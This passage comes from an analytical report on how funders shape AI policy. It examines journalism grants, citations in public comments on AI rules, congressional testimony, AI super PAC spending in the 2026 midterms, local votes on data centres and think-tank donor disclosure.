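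For newspapers, most of the evidence concerns what donors and Tarbell hope to achieve. In its appeal for donations, Tarbell lists journalists' scepticism about the dangers of advanced AI among the reasons that coverage falls short, and it wants AI reported with at least the urgency of climate change. It therefore hopes to change coverage as well as increase it. Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation, saying that Tarbell's journalists often asked better questions than their senior colleagues and made fewer factual errors. He stressed that this didn't mean they shared his opinions. His testimony is useful, but Tarbell's journalists write about his work and he wanted Tarbell to get the money.

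A researcher could test whether funding steers fellows' coverage by comparing their articles with those that other reporters at the same outlets wrote about AI in the same months. People who didn't know which articles were by fellows could score each one's topic, tone and choice of experts. OpenAI's local-news money would be easier to study. The American Journalism Project supports more than 50 news organisations, and 31 received grants under the first deal, which leaves about 20 for comparison. If coverage of AI companies became gentler after 2023 at the 31 but not at the others, the grants would be a plausible cause, unless the grant recipients were already the most enthusiastic about AI.

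## Who supplies the evidence that officials read?

Officials follow the news, but they also receive evidence written for them. Agencies publish the comments people send them, and Congress publishes committee reports and hearing transcripts. Researchers can use these records to see who supplied the evidence and whose work it cited.

### What commenters cite

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 federal requests for comment on AI, each of which the government had later followed with a response such as guidance or a report. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and dropped the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. They also removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. Individuals wrote about 80 percent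 of the short comments, so the results describe organisations much better than they describe the public.

The White House's request for comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses, probably most of the comments the researchers started with. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and links differences in who took part to each government's outreach and consultation design. In Australia, 36 percent of respondents were individuals and 24 percent were firms.

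Tran and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the sentences that cited sources and match each one to its source. To check the model, they marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found about 90 percent of the citing sentences, and about 82 percent of the sentences it returned were correct. For links and footnotes, both figures were around 80 percent. The comments contained 26,540 usable citations, of which 54 percent were to websites, 20 percent to research articles, 19 percent to government documents and 6 percent to laws or court cases.

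The table shows how many sources each group cited relative to a business comment of the same length. A dagger marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade association | 1.7 | 1.1† | 3.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8† |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
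| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2† |

A business comment of typical length would cite about four sources, and a university comment nearly ten. Trade associations cited laws and court cases far more often than their member companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate how much evidence industry supplies.

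### Are companies flooding the agencies?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that companies can gain control of a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they send it. Wagner calls this "information capture". In public comments on AI, businesses cited fewer research articles than every group except individuals and trade associations. If companies were capturing regulators through these comments, one would expect them to supply the most technical evidence, so Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. They add that industry has large advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying, testimony and the media narratives that Birhane and colleagues catalogued.

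That conclusion is reasonable, but the method can't fully test Wagner's theory, because Wagner was worried about volume and the main comparison holds length constant. In the study's model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business could match a university by writing twice as much. The researchers also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, though only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

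Companies can also supply information without citing a source. A chipmaker that tells an agency how long a new licence rule would delay its shipments may have nothing to cite, because only the company knows. Tran and colleagues say that businesses' thin citations conflict with their own calls for "evidence-based policymaking". This criticism is fair when a company makes unsourced general claims about innovation, but less fair when it describes its own operations.

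### Citing one's own work

Of 779 commenters, 56 percent cited something their own organisation had produced, and 38 commenters made 55 percent of all 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in citing their own evidence. They had expected businesses to do it more, because a study of food companies' comments on public health had found that industry did.

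When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of those citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. This finding is weak evidence against businesses because it rests on 117 citations, and AI researchers everywhere post papers early. Across all commenters, 42 percent of research citations were to preprints, with no reliable difference between groups once the researchers adjusted for comment length and repeat commenters.

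The paper's discussion says that "Business commenters most often refer to their own research", but its figures contradict this. Universities' own researchers wrote 40 percent of the research that universities cited, compared with 16 percent for businesses. Universities' self-citation is also less self-serving than the 40 percent figure suggests, because a professor who cites a stranger in another department counts as citing their own organisation. A think tank with 30 staff that cites itself is more likely to be promoting the same few people's work.

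Donors could matter most when groups cite their own work. A foundation or company can pay for a report, and the group that wrote it can then present it to one agency after another. Tran and colleagues didn't examine who funds the 38 heaviest self-citers. Matching them with grant records would show whether a few donors paid for much of this evidence, but not whether the donors changed its conclusions.

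### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret these differences using a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007). Pielke distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow an official's choices, usually towards one policy, from honest brokers, who try to widen them. On AI audits, for example, an advocate might present the research that supports making them mandatory. A broker would present the evidence on mandatory audits, voluntary audits, legal liability and no new rule, and leave the choice to the official. Pielke accepts advocacy as a normal part of democracy and objects mainly to experts who push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

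Tran and colleagues classify civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cited every kind of source heavily. They describe businesses as issue advocates because businesses cited few sources, mostly websites. Universities come closer to a third type, the science arbiter, who answers factual questions without recommending a policy.

The data don't fully support the labels. A group can cite 60 varied sources in support of a single bill, and the official in the earlier example was badly misled by 17 genuine studies from a company. Tran and colleagues concede that they didn't record which policies a comment endorsed, yet they call the business pattern "clear evidence" of advocacy.

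In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) compared the positions taken in responses to the AI Action Plan request. They read 45 responses closely and used a language model to classify the rest. Industry mostly wanted American leadership, light regulation and preemption, though Anthropic was a notable exception in arguing for safety. Civil society wanted safeguards, accountability and copyright protection. The comparison is imprecise because the model classified banks, PepsiCo and all trade associations as "civil society".

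Experts may not fit Pielke's types neatly either. *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers*, a survey of American and German scientists who worked on the COVID-19 pandemic, found both types, but the largest group, the "Moderate Mainstreamers", fit neither.

### Does a citation change the rule?

Counting citations shows what reached an agency, but not whether anyone there read it or acted on it. Many of the 40 requests never led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no final rule to compare with the comments. They also didn't examine how commenters used each source. A company might cite a study of biased hiring software to dispute it.

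Earlier research on rulemaking is mixed on how much comments influence rules. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court. *Hall of Mirrors* found that some agencies cite a company more often when its grantee has commented too, but those citations may not show that the company influenced the rule.

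### Different science for each party

Congress has no duty to answer comments, so its members and their staff can choose their evidence more freely. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) matched about 49,000 committee documents and 191,000 think-tank documents from 1995 to 2021 with the scientific papers they cited. All the think tanks had a clear political leaning.

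Only 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides of the party divide. That figure exaggerates the split, because a paper cited in only one document can't be shared. To allow for this, the researchers reshuffled the citations at random and found that 12 to 13 percent would have been shared if party made no difference. Among papers with at least two citations, committees of both parties cited 31 percent, compared with an expected 59 percent. For think tanks, the figures were 21 and 51 percent.

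Because the parties also work on different subjects, Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles, and still found little overlap in the research they cited. One pair consisted of reports on the minimum wage from the left-of-centre Urban Institute and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute. The first cited research on who gains and loses income, while the second cited almost only research on jobs. Just one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both reports. Even if every cited paper is sound, an aide who read only one report would miss much of the relevant evidence.

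Committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those under Republican control, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely as right-leaning ones. Donors may have contributed to these differences, but the study doesn't test their influence and offers other possible reasons, including lower trust in scientists among Republicans. In its survey of officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96 percent of Democrats but 64 percent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased knowledge.

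Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that citations shared by both parties were especially scarce in computer science, at 20 to 25 percent of the expected rate, compared with about half in economics. Computer science is the closest the research comes to AI, but the records end before ChatGPT's release, and opinion on AI doesn't divide neatly by party. For example, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote an AI bill together.

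### What 231 think tanks supply

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, August 2026) shifts the focus from the politicians who use research to the think tanks that package it. It traces citations among nearly two million policy documents published between 1998 and September 2021 by 231 American think tanks and more than 100 federal, state and city bodies.

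Think tanks were the most common source of the science-based documents that government bodies cited, and supplied close to 58 percent of those cited by Congress. A document counted as science-based if it cited a single scientific publication. When government bodies cited documents that contained no science, they mostly cited one another. Kim and colleagues call think tanks the "dominant" suppliers of science-based knowledge, but the comparison included only think tanks, governments and international organisations, not companies or universities.

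Committees preferred think tanks that shared their politics. When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50 percent higher, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20 percent lower. In the Senate, the odds were also higher for left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning ones. This is roughly what Hall and Deardorff's model would predict.

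Think tanks also favored political allies in their citations. Left-leaning ones cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning ones cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The sample had 72 left-leaning institutes and 49 right-leaning ones, which made some imbalance inevitable but doesn't explain a ratio of ten to one. Left-leaning think tanks have also become more insular over time.

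Documents that cited science were less partisan in their other citations, mainly because they drew on institutes with no clear leaning, such as RAND. A donor who wants to reach both parties therefore has a good reason to fund RAND, as Open Philanthropy did. When Kim and colleagues measured how central each think tank was to the network, they adjusted for its revenue but not for the sources of that revenue. They also warn that less divisive topics may attract more research, so science itself may not reduce partisanship.

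### Who testified about AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. But the paper's own appendix lists 21 witnesses:

- Eight worked for technology companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic.
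- Three combined research with industry ties, and two had left the industry.
- Four were academics without such ties.
- Three represented the news media and broadcasters, and one was a state official.

Current company staff made up 38 percent of the witnesses. Including everyone with past or partial ties raises the share to 62 percent, but that would treat Yoshua Bengio as an industry representative, along with Helen Toner of CSET, an Open Philanthropy grantee. The witnesses at the second hearing were Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, all of whom take catastrophic risk seriously. Nobody came from a union or a civil rights organisation, which supports the complaint that present harms received less attention, although two of the six sessions were about journalism and election deepfakes.

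Leach identifies three ideas that company witnesses promoted and senators repeated. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of climate change and cancer but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". Blumenthal later listed similar benefits without that qualification. Leach treats such claims as hype, but that judgement has become harder to defend as AI has improved.

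Another argument was that nobody can stop AI. Nvidia's chief scientist said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal thought a pause in development wouldn't happen. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies are building technology that serves American values and that heavy regulation would be foreign to them.

The quotations show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but they don't show who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, months before the Nvidia witness used it at the third. Leach gives examples of each idea rather than counting how often people expressed or challenged it. These ideas didn't rule out regulation, since Blumenthal was proposing licences for AI developers at the time.

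### What the records miss

An aide who hears an argument in conversation has no document to cite. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that citations leave out private briefings, lobbying, media attention, social networks and people who move between jobs. Much of the spending on AI policy goes to these channels. A citation count would barely reflect the Center for AI Policy's 400 congressional meetings or the work of a Horizon fellow who briefs a senator every morning.

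Draft text is even harder to trace. RAND's drafts for Biden's executive order may have had more effect than any comment in Tran and colleagues' collection, but the order didn't credit them, and the public learned of them from a reporter. Tran and colleagues obtained 146 comments that weren't public through a freedom-of-information request. Nobody can use such a request to get a draft bill that a lobbyist emails to a senator's office, because the federal freedom-of-information law doesn't cover Congress.

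Budget cuts can make legislators more dependent on lobbyists for expertise. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, an interviewee recalled that cuts had shrunk the legislature's research staff, so the "subject matter experts were the lobbyists now".

Businesses' short reference lists could be a sign of better access to officials rather than weaker influence. A company that can get a meeting with the head of an agency has little need to fill its written comment with footnotes, while a university researcher may have no other way to be heard. To test this, a researcher would need to compare each organisation's comments with a complete list of its private meetings on the same request, but for most of these requests no such list is public.

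## Did election spending win support for the funded positions?

Super PACs must report what they spend for or against each federal candidate, whereas private meetings leave few public records. The November 2026 US midterms were the first elections in which AI money was large enough to study through these reports. Two networks with opposing aims spent most of it.

### Leading the Future and Public First

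Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That figure probably included pledges, since The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $50 million by the end of 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors. The group has a Democratic arm called Think Big and a Republican arm called American Mission, and it has ties to Build American AI, the group that hired influencers.

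Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is one of its leaders. It also has an arm for each party, and its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. Even with this condition, a gift that covers the group's other work leaves it with more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

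Spending totals for the election range from $79 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The $250 million total in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, also includes about $170 million from cryptocurrency super PACs, so less than a third of it came from AI super PACs.

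Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports a third figure, over $180 million, for what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. This includes money the recipients had not spent, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. The tracker also leaves out state races. Leading the Future helped to fund a PAC supporting a candidate for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026), and Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reports that committees funded by Meta planned to spend $65 million at state level. Staff and advertising that named no candidate presumably account for some of the remaining difference.

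The networks' own announcements also need care. In April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, a tally of federal filings showed a little over $75 million. Pledges and affiliates that don't file with the FEC may explain the difference, but a network that hopes to frighten politicians also has reason to announce the largest number it can.

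### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to keep him out of Congress, and it spent more than $8.1 million against him.

Estimates of Public First's spending on his behalf vary. Stan puts it at about $15 million, while Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts it at roughly $12 million, out of more than $18 million from all the groups that favour strict AI rules. Sledge's analysis of federal records implies about $13 million. The reporters probably used filings from different dates and counted different committees as part of the network.

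Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future had achieved its aim, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety too. He supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. On election night, Lasher told both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

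Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, adds that Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. About $18 million, including Bloomberg's money, therefore went towards beating Bores, and $18 million or $19 million went towards electing him. The two sides were as evenly matched as those in many of the lobbying fights that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, so the result is weak evidence of what either side's money could have done alone.

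Rogelberg's headline also simplifies who the opponents were. The money came largely from people and groups close to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is reasonable to call the contest a proxy war, but neither company bought the advertisements directly.

The attack may even have helped Bores, though more than $18 million of advertising in his favor is a simpler explanation for his rise. He had polled in single digits before the attack began, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Supporters of AI rules say voters became more likely to back him when they learned who was paying for the attacks.

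### How to win 92 percent of the time

Outside New York, the networks' records looked excellent. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and one had lost. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future is modelled, shows how easily a group can get a high win rate by backing favourites. A spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

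A network with no influence could do nearly as well. If it backed 74 candidates who were going to win anyway and picked the winner in half of the 18 close races, it would finish with 83 wins out of 92, or 90 percent.

White also calculates that about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went on candidates who lost. That makes Fairshake look worse than it should, because a sensible campaigner spends most where the result is in doubt. The classification's general-election ratings come from the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, and date from late October, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Elections*. If early spending had helped turn a close contest into a safe one by then, the tracker would misclassify it as money spent on a certain winner.

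The AI networks were even more cautious in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending on a sure winner can't change who sits in Congress, but it may make the winner more willing to listen to the funders.

### November's losses

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other close race in November. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, though White puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

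The table shows the close races in which White reports AI money. Public First and Guardrails Alliance favour stronger rules. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
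| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Democrat |
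| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican |

Democrats won all eight races that had a Democratic candidate. In Nebraska, the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted these results. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026) describes a very strong election for Democrats, who beat public polls by a little more than four points. Leading the Future's losses in November are therefore poor evidence that voters rejected light regulation, and Public First's win in Colorado is poor evidence that they wanted safeguards.

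White's larger claim, that crypto and AI money "got clobbered" in competitive races, depends heavily on one contest. Of the $74.7 million White counts on the losing side, $64 million was cryptocurrency money spent against Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

### How much does campaign advertising persuade?

The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which voters receive a campaign's messages and compare them with the others. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that the messages had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in a general election. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels don't tell voters whom or what to support.

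Most of those experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, and television may work differently. In 2006, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel and colleagues got the Texas governor's re-election campaign to vary its early television advertising at random across the state. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon faded. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments with advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. Seeing one advertisement moved voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points. A shift of that size from one candidate to the other narrows the gap by 1.4 points, which could generally decide only a very close race.

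On this evidence, $4.8 million was unlikely to save a Republican in a Democratic year. Primaries offered better value, and the two networks spent $50.7 million on them. But $21.3 million of that went to Bores's primary, where much of the advertising probably cancelled out.

The networks were paying to elect sympathetic legislators, so even a win would not have shown that voters agreed with their arguments. Fortune (2026) reported from the Illinois primaries in March that the AI and crypto industries' advertisements seldom mentioned either technology. An advertisement could persuade a voter to support the candidate without mentioning the argument that state AI laws should give way to a national rulebook.

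### Voters and data centres

The clearest vote on AI was about data centres, an issue neither network had adopted as its cause. On the same day, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of these votes and lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned all data centres. Some votes elsewhere were only advisory. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, said the city council should not approve data centres for AI, and that 83 percent in Chouteau Township opposed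 them.

A town is more likely to hold such a vote if its residents are already angry, so these places aren't a random sample, but the opposition is widespread. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and an October poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones.

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces the campaign partly to Black environmental organisers, who had fought data centres for years over pollution and utility bills. So the opposition probably began before AI super PACs existed. People living near a site also had their own reasons to object, such as noise and the demand for water and electricity.

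It is much less clear who paid for the 41 campaigns. No national total for either side is widely known, and local committees' accounts are scattered among state and county offices. National groups could have paid for leaflets or lawyers once the cause was popular. The developers' spending matters just as much, because if they spent heavily and lost, the votes are strong evidence that money couldn't overcome a view people already held. If they hardly campaigned, the votes show only that the view was popular. But in Bores's primary, Public First spent at least $12 million supporting him over a rival who was tougher on data centres, so the network evidently wasn't paying to spread opposition to data centres.

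Candidates also campaigned on data centres. Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won despite the crypto industry's $64 million in spending. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats, though Brown was also running in a year that favoured his party.

Poll results differ on how much AI mattered to voters. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cited in June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. In a national poll after the election, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. By then, Coxon's resignation in September had made AI far more prominent. The ranking is still probably a better guide to how AI compared with rents or healthcare, because people asked about one issue at a time can call any number of them crucial.

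### Does the threat still work?

Super PACs can influence legislators without winning many races or even spending much. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* explains that AIPAC, a pro-Israel group, has influence because legislators know it will fund the rivals of those who oppose it. Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC, copied this strategy in 2024 and took credit when Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat.

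Suppose a member of Congress thinks that sponsoring an AI bill carries a 5 percent risk of provoking $8 million in attack advertisements, which would reduce the chance of re-election by ten percentage points. The expected loss is only half a percentage point. But few voters reward a member for sponsoring an obscure bill, so leaving it to somebody else may still look wise. Hundreds of members could make the same calculation even if the network could afford only ten such attacks. The bills they never introduced would not show up in any count of wins and losses.

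The attack on Bores weakened the threat, because it drew more than twice as much money to his side. A member who expects that kind of help has much less to fear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians weren't particularly afraid of. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but an unnamed person familiar with the network's strategy also thought the network was unlikely to attack another candidate that way.

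Carson called the primary a "tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for AI safety. He argued that it had shown how much money the movement could raise, and that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Public First failed to elect its candidate, but it showed that it could outspend Leading the Future in a single race. Carson's claim about OpenAI is harder to accept, because the White House was also becoming more interested in regulating advanced models at the time, which may have influenced the company.

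Most Republicans backed by either network lost in November, so Public First overstated its case when it afterward called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The Future of Life Institute went further in Kleinman (2026), *Statement*, saying that "The pro-human movement is winning" and that voters had rebuked candidates who took money from Silicon Valley. But the network Anthropic backs and a super PAC funded by a cryptocurrency billionaire both helped the winner in Colorado.

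Leading the Future has been quieter. In its statement on the night Bores lost, it didn't mention him by name and stressed its support for "strong and smart guardrails". In July its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its resources would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that measure, every safe seat its candidates win counts as a success, though those members may owe the network very little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

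Researchers could use the next Congress to check whether fear of the networks still affects legislation. Members facing a difficult primary have reason to worry about attack advertisements that retiring members don't. If they became less willing than retiring members to sponsor AI bills after Leading the Future launched, and the gap closed after the midterms, that would suggest the threat had deterred them for a while. Researchers would have to allow for data centres, which gave members facing re-election a new reason to support regulation.

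## Do disclosure and funding safeguards work?

Super PACs must name their donors, so New Yorkers could find out who was paying to attack Alex Bores. Supporters of AI rules say this disclosure won him votes. Most American think tanks don't have to name their donors. Reformers want them to do so, so that officials and journalists can consider the funding when they read the research.

### How much think tanks reveal

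On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 35 percent of surveyed think tanks in North America disclose their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa. These figures are only a rough guide because the survey, described by Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán (2025) in *State of the Sector Report 2025*, received 333 usable replies from more than 3,000 contacts and relied on think tanks to describe themselves. Institutes that hide their donors may also be less willing to answer a questionnaire about money, in which case the true disclosure rates would be lower.

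The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, published in January 2025, examined what 50 prominent American think tanks publish about their donors. It found that 18 named no donors, 23 were partly open and nine were transparent. So 64 percent published some kind of donor list, nearly twice the survey's rate for North America. Both figures could be right, since the best-known institutes face more scrutiny, and an institute that conceals some donors may not describe itself as disclosing its funding.

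The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that the institute's database covered 75 foreign policy think tanks by March 2026, and that about 40 percent of them disclosed no donors. This doesn't show that secrecy has increased, because the list of think tanks changed.

The Quincy Institute rates think tanks' funding transparency out of five stars. A think tank earns one star for publishing a donor list, one if no donor of $10,000 or more is anonymous, and one for updating the list every year. It earns two more for publishing exact amounts, or one more for grouping donors into four or more funding bands. Transparify, an earlier project, also used five stars and gave the fifth only to think tanks that published the exact amount from each donor. In Britain, Who Funds You? grades think tanks from A to E, based on whether they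 publish their income, their funders' names and the amounts given. In 2022 it gave the Institute of Economic Affairs an E.

Ratings may shame some think tanks into disclosing their funders. Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2015* (2015) rated 49 of 169 think tanks as transparent, up from 25 two years before. Transparify had contacted the think tanks about their scores, but it had no comparison group that it did not contact. It last updated its ratings in 2018.

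A good score leaves a lot out, because none of these scales measures what a donor asked for. The disclosed amounts can also be vague. The top band in the Council on Foreign Relations' corporate programme starts at $100,000, so a company that gave $10 million would appear in the same band as one that gave $100,000. Quincy's database records only money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, so it misses most of the philanthropic and corporate money in AI policy.

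The American Enterprise Institute got no stars, but OpenAI and the MacArthur Foundation have both announced grants to it. Disclosure by funders may be the easiest way to make AI policy funding more transparent. A few large funders could publish every grant and its conditions without waiting for hundreds of recipients to do so.

### What official records miss

| Record | What it reveals | What it misses |
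|---|---|---|
| US tax return (Form 990) | A charity's budget, top salaries and grants to others | The names of a public charity's donors |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act | Political or publicity work in the US at a foreign principal's request or direction | Foreign gifts that come without such a request; academic work is also exempt |
| House of Representatives witness form | Money from the US and foreign governments related to the hearing | Most money from companies and philanthropists |
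| EU Transparency Register | A think tank's budget, and donors who give over €10,000 and over 10 percent of it | Donors who give a smaller share |

Tax returns also disclose gifts late. If a charity's financial year ends in December, a gift it receives in January 2026 may not show up until November 2027. Under the European rule, eleven technology companies could fund a think tank's entire budget in equal shares of about 9 percent, and the think tank would not have to name any of them in the register.

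A witness at a House hearing on AI audits could fill in the disclosure form correctly without mentioning a grant from OpenAI or Coefficient Giving. Some witnesses volunteer more, as Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute did when he listed money from three defence companies before testifying about military drones. But the Quincy Institute reports that many witnesses ignore the form, and that 34 percent of think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 came from institutes that name no donors.

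Quincy wants Congress to require nonprofits that try to influence policy to disclose every corporate or government donor that gives more than $10,000. That would reveal a gift from OpenAI, but not one from its president, Greg Brockman, or from Jaan Tallinn. Individuals supply much of the money on both sides of the AI debate, so the proposal would leave a large gap in disclosure.

### Does disclosure improve anyone's judgement?

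Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. They were advised by other students who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
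|---|---|---|
| Paid for an accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| Paid for a high guess, without the listener's knowledge | $20 | $17 |
| Paid for a high guess, with the listener's knowledge | $24 | $18 |

Listeners who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3. But disclosure had also led advisers to raise their advice by $4, so these listeners' guesses were still higher than those of listeners who didn't know about the conflict. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned.

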